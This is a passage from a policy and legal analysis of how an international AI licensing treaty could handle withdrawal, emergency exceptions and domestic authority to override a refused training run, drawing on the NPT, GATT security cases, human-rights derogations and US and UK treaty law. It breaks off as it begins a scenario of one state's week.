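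The Security Council took a similar position on the NPT in Resolution 1887 of 2009. It affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing. It also encouraged suppliers of nuclear material and equipment to reserve a right to demand them back if the recipient ended or violated its safeguards agreement, the inspection agreement that NPT members without nuclear weapons must conclude. Because the Council only encouraged this, each supplier still has to write the condition into its own deals.

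Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, appears to go further in favour of the withdrawing state. In a law journal article that TASS reported, he argued that leaving the NPT "removes any international legal liability regarding the development of nuclear weapons". He relies on the rule that treaties do not bind states that are not parties to them, and points to India, Pakistan and Israel, which have nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT.

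Medvedev's conclusion is compatible with Article 70 for weapons work that begins after a valid exit, but it does not excuse work that began earlier. The comparison with India, Pakistan and Israel is also weak, because the NPT entitles its members to take part in exchanges of nuclear equipment, materials and information for peaceful use, and a former member may have built its programme with that help. A former member of an AI treaty might likewise leave with chips it could buy only because it had joined, and with knowledge of its rivals' data centres that it gained as a member.

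A right of return could work for chips. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines built only by the Dutch company ASML. A return condition in a few firms' contracts would cover most of the world's supply. The condition would be least useful against the United States, which could hardly be made to return American-designed chips to an American company. If it refused, Taiwan and the Netherlands could at most withhold replacements.

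The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own survival clause, reproduced on the Federation of American Scientists page *Article XVI*. Withdrawal does not affect states' obligations under other international law, in particular the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of chemical weapons in war. A state that leaves the convention therefore remains under an older ban. State A would have no older ban on large training runs, so the drafters must write down every duty they want to survive withdrawal.

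Article 70 allows a treaty to impose duties that outlast membership, since it applies only where the treaty does not provide otherwise. Members could agree in advance that a state that leaves must still protect the secrets it learned through inspections and warn others of serious accidents. Those duties are a light burden, and a departing state might honour them. A would be less likely to honour a duty never to train above the threshold, since that would leave it with nothing to gain by withdrawing.

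### Leaving without the chips

That is close to what Article XV of the MIRI draft does. A country that leaves must hand over or permanently disable its equipment for making advanced chips and every "covered chip cluster", meaning any with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The clause makes no exception for chips that only run existing models, so the country would lose much of its ordinary AI service as well as its capacity to train new models. After leaving, it would still face the draft's Protective Actions if credible evidence showed that it was trying to build superintelligence.

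Scher and colleagues acknowledge that removing hardware goes further than the past withdrawal provisions they readily found. They cite the Security Council's sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test as precedent for keeping a former member subject to action. This is a weak precedent for an AI treaty, because the United States or China could veto similar sanctions against itself. Scher and colleagues also concede that the sanctions did not stop North Korea.

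The article has practical gaps as well. It sets no dates within the 12 months, so a leaver could keep its largest cluster until the end, and A needs the cluster for only 100 days. The article leaves open whether the withdrawal still takes effect if the chips are in place when the year is over. If the leaver is the United States or China, it sits on the Executive Council, which must approve the chips' new custodian by consensus. Neither Article XV nor the article on the Council suspends a leaver's vote, so it could reject every proposed custodian. It would still have to disable the chips, but it would have gained months while the Council argued.

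The parties could avoid some of this by arranging control over the hardware before anyone wants to leave. Scher and colleagues mention several ways to do this but left them out of their draft, which they say sticks to "minimal deterrence methods".

One is to keep important clusters in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner withdrew. A would then have to build a new data centre at home and find chips for it. Even if it had the chips, matching the fastest construction time on record would add about four months. That would raise A's breakout time from 100 days to about 220, so the others would have their 135 days. But this depends on the host's cooperation, and A might bribe or threaten it. A would also worry that the host could seize its chips in a quarrel unrelated to AI.

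Another is a shared shut-off, which would let the United States and China each permanently disable the other's clusters. It could work much faster than the 45 days assumed above. But a government would still have to decide to use it, knowing that the other could respond in kind. Both would also have to trust that nobody could trigger it by mistake or by hacking.

Licensed chips avoid the need for that decision because they would stop working unless several parties regularly renewed their approval. If each approval lasted 30 days, A's run would stop by day 30 unless the others renewed their approval, even if they spent their full 60 days debating what to do next. However, the mechanism for this would have to be built into new chips, so A could still train on its older ones unless inspectors controlled those separately.

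Rivals would also need to trust the locks. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, discuss a proposed device that would sit alongside an AI chip, enforce agreed rules and report on the chip's activity. If two blocs did not trust each other, each could design and make its own version of the device's security processor. Every operation would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs disagreed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the extra overhead might be tolerable, for example if the total rose from 5 to 10 per cent. They advise against letting one bloc alone make the processor for the other's chips, since it could plant a flaw in the licensing mechanism that let it restrict those chips in unexpected ways. Their scheme also relies on intelligence agencies to look for tampering and for hidden stocks of chips without the device.

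One objection to all these arrangements, and to Article XV most of all, is that a right to withdraw means little if a government must leave without its chips. The government would be giving up power that it could not take back, so a superpower has little reason to sign such a treaty.

The drafters reply that they are assuming a world where leaders already fear superintelligence and members keep AI hardware away from non-members. A country could then join and have chips to run existing models, or stay outside and have either no chips or the constant risk that members would disrupt its work. Leaving would therefore be unattractive whatever the withdrawal article contained. The drafters also admit that they have no particular expertise in withdrawal terms and little confidence in the ones they chose, and they expect hard bargaining over them.

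The reply is reasonable for a country that depends on other members for its chips. It is much less convincing for State A, which already has chips and is leaving because it now fears B more than it fears the technology. If leaving were as unattractive as the drafters expect, the removal clause would add little deterrence and would still make the treaty harder to ratify. The clause is mainly useful for taking away a departing state's means to train, and A is unlikely to cooperate with that.

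A licensing treaty could ask for less than the MIRI draft, since it permits large training runs and needs to control only the chips that could carry out a refused one. If the licensing threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 3,000 H100s could reach it in a year at the speed that Scher and colleagues estimate. A could keep its smaller clusters for hospitals, companies and government offices, provided that inspectors could check that it had not linked them together. The clause might read as follows, again with placeholder numbers:

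> Withdrawal takes effect 180 days after notice. If a Party revokes its notice, any new notice begins a new 180-day period. From the day of notice, the withdrawing Party shall start no run that requires a licence, add no chips to its declared clusters and keep all declared sites open to inspection. Within 30 days it shall disable, or transfer to an agreed host State, every cluster able to complete a run above the licensing threshold within one year. It may keep its other chips. It has no vote on matters concerning its own withdrawal. It remains responsible for earlier breaches and shall delete any model trained in breach of this Agreement.

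The 180 days cover the whole of A's run and exceed the 135 days the others need. The 30-day deadline is more useful, because it forces A to show early whether it means to comply. If A started training on the day it gave notice and then refused to disable the cluster on day 30, it would have 70 days of training left, while the others would still need 105 days to decide and act. To stop the run in time, they would have to make most of their decisions before A gave notice, or already have some control over its chips.

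## Writing the emergency exception

A temporary emergency exception would let State A go ahead with one refused run without leaving the treaty. Inspectors could stay at the cluster, so the other members would at least see what A was doing.

This arrangement suits measures that a government can reverse, such as a tariff or an airspace closure. The government can lift them when the crisis ends, and the treaty then works much as before. But a training run produces a model that A would still have after the emergency. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

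The emergency might never end. If State B gets ahead of State A this year, it may well still be ahead next year, and an exception that lasts as long as the danger could become a permanent exemption from approval. Drafters therefore need rules for the trained model as well as the training run, and they can copy little from existing treaties.

### Exceptions that trust the state's judgement

Article 89 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, is about as loose as an exception can be. In wartime, the convention does not limit the "freedom of action" of the states affected. Any member gets the same freedom if it declares a national emergency and notifies the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization. The article requires no reasons, sets no end date and gives the Council nothing to decide. If an AI agreement copied this article, A could start training on the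 day it sent its notice.

The same convention contains a narrower power to close airspace. Article 9(b), as published by the legal database PacLII, lets a state restrict flights over its territory immediately in an emergency, but only temporarily and without distinguishing between foreign aircraft by nationality. A government that wants to keep out a rival's aircraft must therefore keep out friendly states' aircraft too, which discourages false claims of emergency. An AI treaty could create a similar deterrent by suspending A's other licensed runs while the emergency run lasts.

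Trade law shows what happens when other states challenge such a claim. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lets a member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". Johnson explains in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings* that the article then lists three kinds of action: those relating to fissionable materials, those relating to the arms trade, and those taken in time of war "or other emergency in international relations".

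The first ruling on the article came in April 2019, in a case that Ukraine brought at the World Trade Organization (WTO) over Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that the exception was self-judging. The panel ruled, in a decision reproduced in *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), that "which it considers" does not extend to the listed situations, so a panel can decide objectively whether an emergency exists. The state still judges what its security requires, but the panel expected it to identify the interest at stake and choose a measure with some plausible connection to that interest.

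*Separating the political from the economic* (Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen, 2021) concludes that the ruling denies members the power to decide alone and lets future panels review abuse. But Russia met the conditions, and the panel found no breach, according to the case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*. The WTO's members adopted the panel's report three weeks later. Because Russia had won, it had little reason to defy the ruling.

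In December 2022, a WTO panel ruled against US tariffs on steel and aluminium in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The four reports share the same holding on Article XXI of the GATT (Alexander 2023). The Office of the US Trade Representative had argued in its *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* that the article's words about war and emergency describe when a state acts, rather than which interests it protects. That reading would have let Washington largely decide for itself whether the tariffs were linked to an emergency. The panel looked for tensions comparable in gravity to war and found none. It recommended that the United States bring the tariffs into line with the GATT (S&P Global 2022).

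USTR (2022) rejected the reports the same day, saying that the United States had held for over 70 years that WTO panels cannot review national security. It added that the WTO had "no authority to second-guess" how a member responds to threats, as quoted by Third World Network. The United States then announced an appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could not hear cases because Washington had blocked new appointments. That put the disputes on hold indefinitely, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*. Japan's trade ministry, METI, records that the WTO never adopted the reports and that Canada, Mexico and India settled their parallel complaints.

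The drafters can obtain outside review by writing the conditions so that the phrase "it considers" does not apply to them, but a major power may ignore the result. The review must also be much faster, since A needs 100 days and China waited more than four and a half years for its ruling after requesting consultations in April 2018.

A might also lose such a case on the merits. B's faster progress through approved runs would hardly amount to tensions comparable to war, but a secret run by B might, if it caused a serious enough crisis.

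### Exceptions with conditions attached

Human-rights treaties set stricter conditions for derogation, the temporary suspension of some treaty rights during an emergency. *Emergency and Escape* (Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, 2011) describes the conditions in Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR). The government must officially proclaim an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", and it may suspend rights only as far as the situation strictly requires. It may never suspend the bans on torture and slavery. It must also tell the UN secretary-general which rights it has suspended, why, and when the measures will end.

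The UN Human Rights Committee can review all this, but Hafner-Burton and colleagues found that international tribunals usually defer to a government's claim that a threat exists. Tribunals are more willing to question whether the measures were necessary and proportionate. States have rarely challenged one another's derogations, and only in the European system. Other governments might be more willing to challenge a training run that threatened them directly.

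A list of actions that no emergency can justify would be useful in an AI treaty. It could include training a model on undeclared chips and releasing that model to the public. A state would find it hard to explain why its emergency required either.

Article 46 of the EU AI Act is closer to A's situation, because it lets a national authority act before the usual check is complete. High-risk AI systems must normally pass a conformity assessment, which establishes whether they meet the Act's requirements, before anyone sells or uses them. For exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life, a national market surveillance authority may authorise a system earlier. The authorisation covers only that country and lasts for a limited time while the assessment continues.

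The authority must inform the other member states and the European Commission of an authorisation, and they have 15 days to object. If nobody objects, the authorisation counts as justified. Otherwise the Commission consults the state concerned and decides whether it is justified. If it is not, the national authority must withdraw it. In urgent cases the police may use a system first and request authorisation afterwards. If the authority refuses, the police must stop using the system at once and discard everything it produced, which is the closest any of these texts comes to addressing what remains after an emergency.

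The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left Article 46 unchanged when it amended the Act that July. But it postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so the exception has no record of use. It also gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive power to supervise many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The new articles on the office's powers do not mention Article 46, so it is somewhat unclear who would authorise such a system in an emergency.

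Article 46 is also easier to make work than A's exception would be, because it covers the sale and use of finished systems among states that already accept the decisions of the Commission and the EU's courts.

### If the treaty is silent

Leaving out an exception does not stop a government from claiming an emergency. Britain made this point in 1947 when it argued that the ICCPR needed a derogation clause to restrain governments. Hafner-Burton and colleagues quote Britain's view that in wartime general international law did not strictly bind states to treaties unless the treaties provided otherwise.

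Today a state would more likely plead necessity. Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001) excuses a breach only if it was the state's only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states owed the obligation, or of the international community. The plea also fails if the state contributed to the emergency, or if the obligation itself rules out necessity.

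The International Court of Justice applied an earlier draft of these conditions in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case of 1997. Hungary had agreed with Czechoslovakia in 1977 to build dams on the Danube, then stopped work in 1989 because of fears for the environment and drinking water. The Court accepted that both were essential interests but rejected Hungary's plea. It found that the dangers were too uncertain to be imminent, that Hungary had other means of dealing with them, and that Hungary had helped bring the situation about. The Court added that a state is not the sole judge of its own necessity, and that even a successful plea would only have suspended Hungary's duties while the necessity lasted.

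State A would have trouble meeting almost every condition. It could file a complaint against B if B is a member, so defying the refusal is probably not its only option. If A has been racing B for years, it has arguably contributed to the danger. The other members would also say that an unapproved frontier run threatens their essential interests, since they created the approval rule to prevent that threat. A's best argument is the Court's remark that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but few forecasts about AI are that certain.

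This makes silence on emergencies fairly safe in law. In practice, though, there may be no court with jurisdiction, and A could publicly plead necessity and finish the run long before anyone ruled on the plea. Drafters who include an exception should also exclude the plea of necessity, because otherwise A could still plead it after failing to meet the exception's conditions.

### Who uses exceptions, and for how long

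Hafner-Burton and colleagues collected notices of derogation from the ICCPR and from the European and American human-rights conventions. They counted 586 derogations by 33 states, 264 of them by Peru. To see who chose to derogate, they used US State Department reports to identify emergencies from 1977 to 2007. They found 1,193 country-years in which a treaty member had an emergency and so could have derogated. Governments derogated in about a fifth of these.

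Stable democracies whose courts could review the executive derogated most often. Stable democracy and judicial review of the executive each roughly doubled the odds of derogating, in separate statistical models that controlled for political violence, population and income. But among countries without such courts, stable democracies were no more likely to derogate than others. This suggests that judges mattered more than voters, although the measure covers only whether courts could review the executive, not whether they did.

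Hafner-Burton and colleagues explain the pattern by domestic politics. By derogating, a government signals to voters and judges that the restrictions are lawful and temporary, which gives it some time. Governments that do not fear their courts can violate the treaty without filing anything. The researchers found no evidence that states derogate to reassure foreign governments, since aid from and trade with the United States and the European Union made no detectable difference.

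Autocracies and countries with weak courts tended to keep derogations in force for long periods. Stable democracies with strong courts did so only when political violence was extreme. Israel, for example, filed one derogation and kept it for many years. States that had derogated once were also far more likely to do it again.

Later studies qualify these findings. *Do Governments Mean Business When They Derogate?*, which covers 1981 to 2008, reports that autocracies committed more violations during derogations, even of rights they are never allowed to suspend, while democracies showed no significant change. During the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *Pandemic Pass?*, democracies were no longer the typical users of derogations. Guatemala filed 18 derogations from the ICCPR and Peru filed 17.

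If the domestic explanation is right, an AI exception would restrain A only when someone in the country could hold its government to the notice. People detained without trial have lawyers and families who complain, but an unlicensed training run has no such obvious victims, and official secrecy would hide most of the facts from a judge. The conditions in the AI treaty would therefore have to provide more of the restraint than treaty conditions do in human-rights law.

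### What an escape should cost

One way to discourage false emergencies is to attach a penalty to using the exception. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) model two countries that first bargain over the penalty for using an escape clause and then set their trade barriers each year. Each government faces unpredictable pressure from its own industries. Without an escape clause, a government under severe pressure breaks the agreement, and cooperation may collapse. With an escape clause, it can raise a barrier temporarily, accept the penalty and return to the agreement. The other country tolerates this because it may need to use the clause itself later.

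If the penalty for using the clause is too low, governments use it constantly and the agreement achieves little, but if the penalty is too high, they ignore the clause and break the agreement when trouble comes. Rosendorff and Milner find that the countries would choose a penalty between these extremes. They also note that the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet strategic weapons, had no escape clause.

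Their model assumes that one period of defection does no lasting damage. For AI, the calculation has to include what the finished model is worth after the emergency. Let *L* be A's loss from an open breach, *K* the lasting value of keeping the model and *e* the immediate value of the run when there is no real emergency. If A may keep the model, the penalty *c* has to satisfy

*e* + *K* < *c* < *L*

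so that A leaves the exception alone in quiet times and prefers it to a breach in an emergency. Suppose *L* is 60, *K* is 30 and *e* is 5, in any unit. The penalty should then be between 35 and 60.

If A has to surrender the model, that loss counts for 30 of the penalty, and the rest should be between 5 and 30. This range is as wide as the one without surrender, and both disappear once keeping the model is worth 55. Beyond that point A would gain from breaking the treaty even in a year without an emergency, and no wording of the exception would help. The other members should still prefer taking the model to imposing a larger fine, because money would not make the model safer.

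A country that uses the GATT's escape clause must compensate the exporters it harms or accept equivalent retaliation. Equivalent retaliation would be a mistake in an AI treaty, because if country A used the emergency exception for an unapproved training run, country B could then do one too. A should instead compensate B in a way that does not add to the race, such as by pausing its other licensed runs.

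A waiting period would help limit repeated use of the exception. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) studies governments with private information about the political pressures they face, and considers making a government wait before it can use an escape clause again. A is in a similar position, because only A knows how worried it is about B. If invoking the exception now means losing it for two years, A has a reason to save it for a serious case.

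### An exception for State A

The following draft combines these ideas. It uses the standing panel of five experts from the strict withdrawal clause, and the numbers are placeholders.

> 1. A Party may start a refused run if (a) a State outside this Agreement has started a run above the licensing threshold, or another Party has started one without approval, and (b) the ordinary procedures would be too slow to meet the danger. A refusal, a delay, or another Party's run under a licence or this Article is not an emergency.
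> 2. Before starting, the Party shall send the international body and all other Parties a notice that states the model's purpose and includes evidence of the event.
> 3. The run shall use only declared clusters and no added chips. It may not use more compute than the refused run or the run that caused the emergency, whichever is smaller. Further training and the generation of training data count towards this limit.
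> 4. The Party may use 30 per cent of the permitted compute before the panel confirms the emergency. The panel shall decide within 30 days. If it does not, the Party may use another 30 per cent, and no more until the panel decides. If the panel rejects the claim, the Party shall stop the run and delete the model.
> 5. Inspectors shall have continuous access. The permission lapses if they lose it.
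> 6. From the first day, the model and all partial versions shall stay on the declared cluster under locks that the Party and the international body control jointly. The Party may use the model only for the purpose stated in the notice.
> 7. The permission expires after 120 days, or earlier if the panel finds that the emergency has ended. The model shall then stay locked unless the body licenses it.
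> 8. The Party shall suspend its other licensed runs during the emergency run and may not use this Article again for 24 months.
> 9. The panel shall publish a review within 90 days of expiry and may order deletion if the evidence was false. Its members serve until their successors take office. No Party may plead necessity to excuse a run that this Article does not permit.

Paragraph 4 is meant to let A start immediately without letting it finish a model before the panel decides. If the permitted run is 10²⁶ FLOP and takes 100 days, A will have used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by day 30, when the panel's decision is due. That is more than it took to train GPT-4. The panel would therefore be too late to prevent a capable model, but it could still stop A from finishing the one it wanted. The limit is set in compute because a limit in days would reward A for using more chips.

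Other members would have reason to prefer this to A's withdrawal, since they would keep their inspectors and a claim on the model. A might find it too strict, because it would have to show its intelligence to the panel and accept foreign locks on its most valuable software. It would agree only if it expected an open breach to leave it worse off.

### How State A could abuse it

Each term gives a determined government something to work with:

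| Term | Possible abuse | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A treats a minor run by a distant outsider as an emergency | The outsider's run sets the compute limit |
| Evidence | A exaggerates the size of the rival run, citing sources it cannot reveal | The panel hears secret evidence and can order deletion |
| Compute cap | A saves its best algorithms for the emergency run and gets more from the same compute | None that is easy to enforce |
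| Provisional 30 per cent | A asks for a run three times larger than it needs, so that the first 30 per cent is nearly enough | The limit also depends on the rival run, and the partial model is locked |
| Expiry | A gives a new notice about the same rival | The 24-month wait |
| Inspection | A restricts access for a week, citing a security incident | The permission lapses |
| Custody | A copies the model, or trains a smaller one on its outputs | Inspectors monitor data leaving the cluster from the first day |
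| Later review | A rejects the findings or blocks new appointments to the panel | Members stay until replaced |

Custody is the weakest of these. Inspectors may detect two terabytes of data leaving a building, but they cannot stop A's engineers from remembering what worked. The stated purpose leaves another loophole. A model that A trained to defend its computer networks might be just as useful for designing its successor, and inspectors would have to examine how A used the model to tell which purpose it served.

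B could exploit the clause too. Under paragraph 1, a run that uses the exception does not count as an emergency for anyone else, but B's government would see a rival training a frontier model without approval. If an outsider's run caused the emergency, B would not need to cite A's run, because that single outside run would entitle every member with a refused application to start immediately.

The treaty could allow only one emergency run at a time, require joint supervision, and make the resulting model available to all members for the stated purpose. This might work when the danger comes from an outsider. But when B is the danger, A would refuse to share the model with it, so the treaty would have to exclude any member that the panel found was training without approval.

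## Deciding who inside a state may override a refusal

A treaty binds State A but not the company that wants to train the model. The company has to obey a refusal only if A's own law requires it to, most likely through a licensing statute that makes it an offence to start a training run that was refused approval. Whether A overrides the refusal therefore depends on who can lift the domestic ban and how quickly.

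In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group argued that American rules on the pesticide methyl bromide broke conditions set under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer. The treaty's members had agreed on those conditions at meetings held after the treaty was made. A federal appeals court held that it could not enforce the members' decisions as law, and that treating them as law would raise doubts about giving legislative power to an international body. An American licensing act should therefore itself make the refusal binding in domestic law, for example by forbidding the regulator to license a refused run.

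Such an act could also outlast the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) says that leaving NATO would not repeal the many American statutes that mention it, because only new legislation can do that. If a leader withdraws from an AI treaty, the laboratory may still be unable to start lawfully, unless the act makes its ban depend on treaty membership.

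### What an American president can do alone

The US Constitution requires the Senate's consent to join a treaty but does not mention leaving one. Congress and the president usually shared the decision to leave in the 19th century, and presidents mostly made it alone in the 20th.

The Supreme Court has heard one case on whether a president can withdraw from a treaty without Congress, *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). President Jimmy Carter had announced the end of a defence treaty with Taiwan, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. Four justices wanted to dismiss the case as a political question, one for Congress and the president to settle. Justice Lewis Powell cast the fifth vote for dismissal on the narrower ground that Congress had taken no formal action against Carter. He wrote that the Court would have had a duty to decide if Congress had done so. Presidents have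 since been free to withdraw in practice, but the Court has never held that they have the right to, even when no statute forbids it.

Congress passed a mild statute of this kind in 2019. The Open Skies Treaty let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, and any member could leave on six months' notice. The statute required the secretaries of state and defence to notify Congress 120 days before the United States gave that notice. On 22 May 2020 they told Congress that the president would not wait, and the government notified the other members the same day. Two House committee chairmen called this a "direct violation" of the law, according to the American Society of International Law. Congress took no formal action.

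The government's defence is in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020). The Office is part of the Justice Department, and the executive branch treats its opinions as binding, though courts do not. The opinion argues that leaving a treaty is part of executing treaties and conducting diplomacy, which are the president's exclusive powers, so Congress cannot make him wait. According to the Congressional Research Service's *OLC*, the Office released the opinion in December 2020, after the exit had become final on 22 November. A drafter who wants the legal basis debated before an exit is final should require the government to publish it at the start.

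In 2023 Congress passed a much stronger law for NATO, which bars the president from suspending or leaving the treaty without an act of Congress or the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The law also prohibits spending on an unapproved exit and requires 180 days' notice to the foreign affairs committees. President Trump said in April 2026 that he was considering withdrawal but did not immediately withdraw, according to The Indian Express' *Trump called NATO a 'paper tiger', then signed Greenland pact* (2026). No court has ruled on the law.

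If a president defied it, a court would probably apply the framework Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, and weakest when Congress has forbidden it. In the last case, the president wins only if the Constitution gives that power exclusively to the president. The Supreme Court accepted such a claim in 2015, about recognising foreign states, so the Office's theory might succeed.

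Finding someone entitled to sue may be harder. A plaintiff must show a concrete injury of their own, which members of Congress have usually failed to do in treaty cases. A suit authorised by the House or the Senate would have a better chance. An early version of the NATO law included a process for authorising such suits, but Congress dropped it from the final text. The NATO Shield Act, a bill introduced in September 2026, would expedite court review and end any withdrawal action after 30 days unless Congress approved it (Raufoglu 2026, *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push 'NATO Shield' Bill*).

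An AI licensing law would be legally stronger than any of these statutes, because it would restrict laboratories rather than what the president tells other governments. The Office of Legal Counsel drew this distinction when it accepted that Congress may pass domestic laws that implement a treaty, add to it or even conflict with it. So even under the executive's own theory, a president could leave the treaty at once and still have no power to license the run. Plaintiffs would also be easier to find, since a competitor that had been refused approval and complied could claim lost business.

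### Emergency powers

A president might try to get around the ban with an emergency statute. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets out how to declare an emergency, but the declaration only activates powers that Congress has granted in other laws. One such law is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block or regulate transactions that involve foreign interests. A president could use it to cut off State B's access to American chips, but not to exempt an American company from a licensing law.

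The Defense Production Act of 1950 is more useful because it lets the president make companies put government contracts first and allocate materials, which could secure chips and electricity for a training run that has been refused approval. The Act gives no general permission to do what another statute forbids. However, section 707 protects companies from damages and penalties for acts that result from complying with an order under the Act, and a laboratory's lawyers would surely cite it. The licensing law should explicitly exclude that defence.

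Congress could also put an exemption in the licensing law itself. The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a plant from limits on hazardous pollutants for up to two years at a time if he or she finds that the technology to comply is unavailable and that an exemption is in the interest of national security. With a similar clause in an AI law, A's leader could lift the ban within hours.

In 1952, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills, without any statute authorizing it, to prevent a strike during the Korean War. A district judge ruled against him after three weeks, but the government kept the mills during the appeal. The Supreme Court also ruled against him, 55 days after the seizure, in the case that produced Jackson's framework, and the owners got their mills back. If a ruling against A took as long, its laboratory would already have used more than half the compute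 for its run.

American courts presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the government, so a ban on training by "any person" might not stop the Department of Energy from training a model in its own laboratories. The licensing law should name public bodies as well.

### Courts that required parliament's consent

British ministers can usually take the country out of a treaty without asking Parliament. But in the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Miller and another) v Secretary of State* (2017), eight of the eleven justices held that ministers needed an act of Parliament before giving notice to leave the European Union. They reasoned that leaving would cut off a source of British law and remove rights that residents held under it, and that only Parliament could make such changes. Lord Reed, dissenting, thought that Parliament had given effect to EU law only for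 as long as Britain was a member, and so had not limited ministers' power to leave.

*Miller* may not help much with an AI treaty. If the licensing act stays in force after withdrawal, giving notice would not change domestic law, so ministers could probably do it without Parliament, though the ban would still apply to the laboratory. If the act lapses on withdrawal, notice would change the law, but the government could argue, like Lord Reed, that Parliament had made the ban conditional on the treaty. It would be safer for the act to state who must consent to withdrawal.

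South Africa's High Court set a stricter rule when the government tried to leave the International Criminal Court. The cabinet decided to leave on 19 October 2016 and deposited its notice the same day, according to the judgment in vLex's *Democratic Alliance v Minister of International Relations and Cooperation and Others*. The constitution requires Parliament to approve most treaties before they bind the country. The court reasoned that the power to do something includes the power to undo it, so Parliament had to approve the exit and repeal the law implementing the treaty, as the Library of Congress' *South Africa* (2017) explains. The government revoked its notice in March 2017.

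The court ruled 126 days after the notice, in time only because the notice period was 12 months. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's 90-day notice period, South Africa would have been out by mid-January. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to revoke a notice only before it takes effect, so a court order to revoke it would have come too late.

*Miller* took 103 days from the first hearing to the final ruling, according to the dates in ICLR's *Regina (Miller and another) v Secretary of State* (2017), which is three days longer than A's run. Parliament then passed a short act, and Britain gave notice that it was leaving the EU on 29 March 2017, two days before the deadline that the House of Commons had backed in December. Requiring Parliament's consent moved the decision from the government to Parliament, but it hardly delayed the notice because the government had not planned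 to give it sooner.

### Where a small leadership decides

China's constitution also gives a legislative body, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the power to ratify and abrogate important treaties. In practice, the top leaders of the Communist Party decide, above all Xi Jinping, and Chinese courts cannot strike down their decision as unconstitutional. The leadership could approve a refused run and complete the legal formalities later. Foreign governments might not find out, because no public debate would be required.

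Such a leadership will not necessarily override refusals more often. It may fear losing control of AI as much as anyone, and it can stop a laboratory as quickly as it can let one proceed. But other members would depend on its leaders continuing to want what they promised.

### What each lock does

| Domestic lock | Effect on speed | Effect on credibility | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of the legislature | Days if most members agree; otherwise months or never | High, because the leader needs other people's votes | A loyal majority may simply approve |
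| Waiting period | Adds its full length | Moderate; it gives warning but no veto | A leader may ignore it, as with Open Skies |
| Written finding | Adds hours or days | Low unless others can examine it | The reasons may be vague or secret |
| Court review | About three weeks for a first ruling in the British and steel cases | High if the court can halt the run early | Nobody may have the right to sue |
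| Criminal liability for the laboratory | None in law, but the company may hesitate | High if the company expects prosecution | Pardons and promises not to prosecute |

A legislature can vote quickly when most members share the alarm. Within three days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress authorised force against those responsible. If B had plainly begun an unapproved run, A's legislature might move about as fast. A vote is slow mainly when many members doubt the leader's claim, which is when other states would most want a delay. A waiting period, by contrast, delays action by the same number of days whether the danger is real or invented.

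American law on covert action offers a workable model for the written finding. The president must sign one before the operation or, if there is no time, within 48 hours of the decision. A finding cannot authorise anyone to break a statute, and the president must normally report it to the congressional intelligence committees. An AI law could handle secret evidence about B in the same way, though a small committee that sees only the government's evidence would find it hard to dispute.

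Criminal liability affects people the leader needs, but the leader may also control the prosecutors. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce, for 75 days, a law that penalised app stores for carrying the Chinese-owned app TikTok. Apple and Google restored TikTok the next month, after the attorney general assured them they would not be penalised, although the law remained in force. An American president could also pardon a laboratory's staff, but only after they had committed the offence, and a pardon would not cancel damages owed to a competitor.

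### Whether the locks favour rivals

All these checks slow democracies more than their rivals. If A's leader has to win a vote and survive a lawsuit while B's leaders need only hold a meeting, A could lose weeks in a race where its lead is a few months. An American senator might reasonably ask why the United States should accept these limits when China's leaders can lift theirs whenever they like.

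The usual reply is that these limits on the leader make a democracy's promise more credible. If B can see that A's leader cannot override a refusal alone, B has less reason to keep its own chips and engineers ready for a race. A public vote would also give B a warning that a secret order would not.

This is plausible for locks that have held, as in Britain and South Africa. It is less plausible for the United States, where a president ignored the 120-day rule the first time it applied to him. Hafner-Burton and colleagues also did not find that derogations reassured foreign governments, though the comparison is loose.

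The treaty may be a better place to deal with the imbalance. If B cannot offer a believable domestic lock, A can ask for a physical one, such as chips that stop working unless several members renew their approval. A could also refuse to bring its own licensing law into force until B accepted. B would probably demand the same chips in A, and the Open Skies case would give it good reason to.

### State A's week

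Suppose A's leader learns of the refusal on a Monday and wants the run to start the following Monday. A's licensing law might contain these terms, with placeholder numbers:

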